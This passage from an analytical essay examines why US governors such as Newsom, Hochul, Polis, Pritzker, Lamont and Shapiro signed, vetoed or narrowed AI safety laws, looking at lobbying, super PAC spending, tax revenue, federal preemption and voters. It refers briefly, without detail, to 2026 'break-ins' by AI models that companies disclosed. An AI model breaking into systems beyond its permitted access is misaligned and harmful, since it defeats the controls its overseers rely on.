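Business groups had opposed the House bill in committee. In *Oppose H.B. 2006*, a memo for the state's chamber of business and industry, Riggleman (2026) argued that the bill would put Pennsylvania out of step with other states. NetChoice objected to its vague definitions, its penalties, and the privacy risks of checking ages and obtaining parents' consent. Representative Jason Ortitay, the senior Republican on the House technology committee, raised a similar privacy concern, saying companies would have to "collect more information on everyone". He was right that a company can't treat children differently without finding out who is a child, and the objection applies equally to Shapiro's proposal.

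The House vote left little time for a compromise. October 21 was the last voting day before the election and traditionally the last for significant bills, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Lawmakers approve school cell phone ban but punt on skill games* (2026). Neither chatbot bill appears to have reached Shapiro before the session ended in November, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in 2027.

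The AI laws he did sign dealt with narrower abuses. In 2025 he approved SB 649, which makes it a felony to use AI-generated voices, images or videos of people to defraud or injure someone, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Signs New Digital Forgery Law*. In October 2026 he signed HB 2474, which strengthens reporting rules for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, as the Altoona Mirror's *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing* (2026) reported. Legislators also voted that month to require advertisers to disclose their use of AI, according to WPXI's *Law requiring advertisers to disclose when they are using AI passes* (2026).

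No frontier AI bill appears to have reached Shapiro, so he has not faced the choice that Newsom and Hochul did. His requests on chatbots and data centers suggest that he is willing to regulate technology companies. But those requests concern children's safety and electric bills, which voters already worry about, so they are weak evidence of whether he would sign a law meant to prevent catastrophes that have not yet happened.

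## What explains the governors' choices on AI

Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and was recommending stricter rules two years later. Polis spent the same two years trying to loosen a law he had signed. Both men campaigned for building reform, so that agenda does not easily explain why they moved in opposite directions on AI.

### The building agenda

Critics on the Democratic left suspect that abundance politics suits the technology industry. A politician who has come to see procedure as an obstacle to housing may readily believe a company that calls safety testing red tape. The law professor Zephyr Teachout, who reviewed *Abundance* for the Washington Monthly in 2025, could not tell whether its authors wanted modest zoning reform or much broader deregulation. Technology money also supports the movement. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder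 Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, announced a $120 million fund for abundance work that year.

The lobbying record gives the critics some support. Chamber of Progress backed California's exemption of factories from environmental review, then asked for vetoes of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. OpenAI compared AI regulation to environmental review when it warned Newsom against a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act.

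Supporters of the agenda reply that they don't object to rules in general, only to those that stop people from getting things they need, such as homes. Klein and Thompson want a government that can do more, which would be an unusual goal for a deregulation campaign. Scott Wiener wrote both housing bills and frontier AI bills in California. Open Philanthropy was for years one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic AI risk, so its funding of the abundance movement is weak evidence that the movement is a front for AI companies.

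The governors keenest on construction were not consistently the most lenient with AI companies, as we would expect if the building agenda had driven AI policy. Polis was both keen on construction and lenient. Pritzker is the clearest counterexample, since he tried to override local zoning across Illinois and signed the only frontier law with compulsory audits. Lamont also goes against the pattern, because he was wary of both state housing mandates and AI rules. Newsom wanted faster building throughout, so his support for it can't explain why his AI policy changed.

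The governors' statements offer little support for the theory. Newsom mentioned neither housing nor CEQA when he vetoed SB 1047 or when he signed SB 53. Polis came closest to linking the subjects. He praised "the minimum amount of regulation" while signing Colorado's new AI law, but he was describing a different bill. Hochul complained of duplication in both environmental reviews and AI rules but didn't compare the two.

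The building reform agenda also did not determine governors' views on AI data centers. Three governors took steps that someone who simply wanted more construction would not have taken: Hochul paused large data centers, Shapiro attached conditions to them, and Pritzker stopped granting them new tax breaks.

A weaker version of the theory, that the housing fight taught governors to avoid advance permits and private lawsuits, is still possible, since none of the three frontier laws relies on either. But AI companies would have fought both anyway, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though it didn't require a permit.

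### Pressure from the industry

AI companies and their trade groups won changes. Colorado's compromise of August 2025 collapsed within a day of their objections, and the California and New York bills both lost provisions that the industry disliked. But industry pressure doesn't explain every outcome. Pritzker signed the Illinois bill unchanged even though NetChoice and TechNet had attacked its audit requirement.

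OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed that bill, so the theory could still hold if governors respond to the big developers rather than the trade groups. That may be partly right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because "the industry" then means whichever companies got the outcome they wanted.

Campaign donations explain even less of the governors' choices. Pritzker, Polis and Lamont are all rich and paid for most of their own campaigns, so they should have been about equally independent of technology donors. Yet Pritzker signed the strictest frontier law, while Polis and Lamont were the most reluctant of the six to regulate. Polis had founded internet companies and may have sympathized with the industry without needing its money. In New York, opponents of the RAISE Act held fundraisers for Hochul, but so did its sponsor.

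Lobbying reports are also imprecise. A company in California lists the bills it lobbied on and its total spending for the quarter, but it doesn't have to divide the total among the bills. One that lobbied on taxes, data centers and SB 53 reports a single figure. In New York, the $300,000 that Transformer traced is what one campaign group spent fighting AI regulation, so the industry's total is at least that much.

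Unions lobbied as well as companies. In the fall of 2026 Newsom signed limits that unions had demanded on how employers can use AI to fire or monitor workers (Johnson 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). A year earlier he had vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, a union-backed bill on AI in discipline and firing. The unions' gains are consistent with the theory that governors respond to pressure, but not with the theory that all of the pressure comes from the technology industry.

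### Leading the Future and the Bores race

The industry's largest political spending went to congressional races. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend without limit but may not coordinate with candidates. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of a16z gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors.

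A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Stan estimated that Public First spent about $15 million for him, while Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both sides implies about $13 million. On either figure, Bores had more AI money behind him than against him, but he finished second in the June 23 primary to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

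The winner also supported AI regulation, so the result was not a defeat for it. Before the primary, Bores warned that the attacks would deter other state lawmakers from regulating AI, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*. The Illinois House had passed its audit bill in May with no votes against. Pritzker signed it 13 days after Bores lost, and Newsom signed his two laws on auditors in September. Some legislators may have dropped bills out of fear, which would be hard to detect, but Illinois and California went ahead. Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

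Leading the Future grew cautious after the primary. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In the biggest exception, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

Win rates are a bad guide to the power of groups like these, because backing safe candidates raises the rate but changes very few results. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) analyzed the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

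As evidence about governors, spending totals have the same weakness. A company may spend most on a bill it expects to lose, and donors often choose politicians who already agree with them. A credible threat to spend can work before anyone spends a dollar. The filings are also incomplete. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules.

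Better evidence of company influence would be a decision that changed soon after companies objected, with no other good reason for the change. The collapse of Colorado's deal comes close. The Bores race doesn't, because none of the six governors was on that ballot and Hochul had already rewritten the RAISE Act.

### Tax revenue from the AI boom

California has a financial reason to keep AI companies happy, unrelated to donations. Longtime CalMatters columnist Walters (2026) argued in *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics* that the state's politicians want to get tougher on AI but depend on the industry's shares to support the budget.

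The money comes mostly through income tax. California taxes investment gains at the same rates as wages. If an engineer at an AI company sells $5 million of shares that cost almost nothing, the state collects more than $600,000. It collects about half that if the share price halves before the sale, and generally nothing if the engineer moves to Texas before selling.

The richest 1% of Californians pay nearly half of the state's personal income tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025), so a boom in their incomes moves the whole budget. In May 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, raised its revenue forecast to $25 billion above the governor's January figure. It attributed almost all of the increase to income tax driven by enthusiasm for AI and the related stock boom, in a passage quoted by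 CalTax (2026). Income tax revenue had grown by nearly 50% in three years, according to the office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026). Newsom's budget forecast, the *May Revision*, put investment gains at 8% of all personal income in 2025. In the previous 30 years they had reached that share only during the dot-com boom, the housing bubble and the pandemic surge.

Newsom's last budget relied largely on the windfall to delay major health care cuts, according to *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026). The money may not last. In November, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) called the boom an apparent speculative bubble. Yu reported that the annual deficit would reach $15 billion by 2028-29 under the office's main forecast, and that a crash in 2027 would raise it to $35 billion.

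Tax collections were still strong that fall. In a state budget newsletter, *Taxes $7.7 billion ahead of forecast since April*, Sisney (2026) estimated that they would be about $30 billion ahead of June's projections by mid-2028 if the pace continued. The Legislative Analyst expected them to be about $11 billion ahead. The gap between the two estimates suggests how uncertain it is how AI shares will perform.

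Newsom became stricter with AI companies even as California came to depend more on the industry, whose success is worth billions of dollars to the state. He vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, before most of the windfall, and signed SB 53 in 2025 as income tax collections were climbing. He released his plan for compulsory audits and emergency shutdowns on November 18, 2026, the same day the Legislative Analyst warned that a crash would cause severe shortfalls.

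The theory also works only if a safety law can cut tax revenue. SB 53's largest fine is $1 million, too little to move the share price of a company worth hundreds of billions. The more serious fear is losing companies and their highly paid staff, but a developer that moved to Texas would probably still have to follow SB 53 to sell its models in California, so the law gives it little reason to leave. Investors might well care, however, about a power to halt a model or cap research.

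Budget worries could still have affected decisions that left no public trace. Newsom did begin his 2024 veto message by noting how many leading AI companies are in California. The explanation has much less support outside the state. Colorado's budget gap gave Polis an opportunity to reopen the AI law, but little reason to do so.

### Threats from Washington

Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI in 2025. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. House Republican leaders tried again in November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) but failed.

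Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight the states' AI laws in court. States whose laws the administration considers "onerous" would also lose any federal broadband money left after they have paid to build networks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

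None of this is a statute, and a president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this point within days of the order. The federal government can ask a court to strike the law down, withhold money if Congress has allowed it to set that condition, or persuade Congress to act.

If these threats worked, governors should have retreated after December 2025. Colorado is weak evidence that they did. Polis signed a milder law weeks after the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the old one, but the talks that produced the new law had begun the previous year. In July the administration was still singling out the 2024 law, which Colorado had by then voted to replace, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

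New York is the clearest counterexample to the view that Trump's order explains the governors' choices. Hochul sent legislators her weaker draft of the RAISE Act two days before the order, so the order can't have caused it, and she signed the act eight days after the order. Lamont and Pritzker signed their laws the following year. All three would have waited if they had taken the order's threat seriously.

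Federal hostility may even have helped the state laws pass. Newsom, Hochul, Pritzker and Lamont all justified acting by saying that Washington had not. A lawsuit from Trump's Justice Department could also be good publicity for a Democrat with national ambitions. So far, the department has targeted state AI laws that don't concern frontier safety. It opposed Colorado's discrimination law, then backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

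Congress is the more serious threat to the frontier laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group objected that this did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

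The bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, Broadband Breakfast reported. Those are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. If Congress set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, for example, it would replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still adopt a 48-hour one. Courts could spend years deciding which of two differently designed laws is stricter. Democrats take over the House in January, so Trahan's version has a better chance than the June draft did.

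### Voters, incidents and ambition

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 even though most Californians supported it when pollsters described it fairly. The difference by 2026 seems to be that voters cared more about the issue.

In an NBC poll cited by Walters, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice of candidate for Congress. Democrats spent more than $100 million on advertisements accusing Republicans of going too easy on AI companies. On election day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan.

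The poll is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests. It combined AI with data centers, so a voter angry about her electric bill and one afraid of an engineered pandemic could give the same answer. People also tend to agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it, and their answers don't show which laws they want. The ballot measures are better evidence because they were real decisions, but they concerned buildings rather than frontier AI. Public opinion therefore explains what Hochul, Pritzker and Shapiro did about data centers better than it explains any frontier law.

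The order of events matters here, because neither the summer's break-ins by AI models nor the November election can explain a decision made before them:

| Decision | Timing | Next election for the governor |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | September 2024, before the break-ins | None as governor, but a likely run for president |
| Newsom signs SB 53 | September 2025, before the break-ins | The same |
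| Hochul narrows the RAISE Act | December 2025, before the break-ins | November 2026 |
| Polis signs Colorado's replacement law | May 2026, before companies disclosed the break-ins | None as governor |
| Lamont signs SB 5 | May 2026, before companies disclosed the break-ins | November 2026 |
| Pritzker signs SB 315 | July 2026, on a bill passed in May | November 2026 |
| Newsom orders work on audits and a kill switch | September 2026, after the break-ins | A likely run for president |

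Only the last decision clearly follows the incidents. Explaining the others requires looking at ambition or ordinary re-election politics. Hochul's decision is the hardest to explain this way, because she removed the RAISE Act's ban on dangerous releases less than a year before an election, even though her state's voters supported the act. She may have judged, probably correctly, that few people would notice the difference between two AI safety laws.

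Polis fits the electoral explanation better than he first appears to. He was leaving office and faced no election in 2026, and he was the governor who kept vetoing technology bills that year. But he had held much the same views in 2024, so this shows at most that nothing pushed him to change them.

Newsom had the strongest incentive to change. *AI's Yin and Yang Role in California Politics* (2026), a Walters column reprinted in the Santa Monica Daily Press, describes him as a longtime ally of the technology industry and a very likely candidate for president in 2028. Walters took the November report as a hint that Newsom would campaign on AI oversight. Newsom's accusation that Trump was "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" supports that reading.

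Ambition can't be the only reason, because people already expected Newsom to run for president when he vetoed SB 1047. In 2024 a candidate could reasonably think that technology donors mattered more than an AI safety bill few voters had heard of. Two years later AI companies were disclosing break-ins by their own models, and Democrats were running advertisements about AI. The break-ins gave him a good public reason to change his policy at about the same time as the campaign gave him a selfish one. His statements since then don't show how much each reason mattered.
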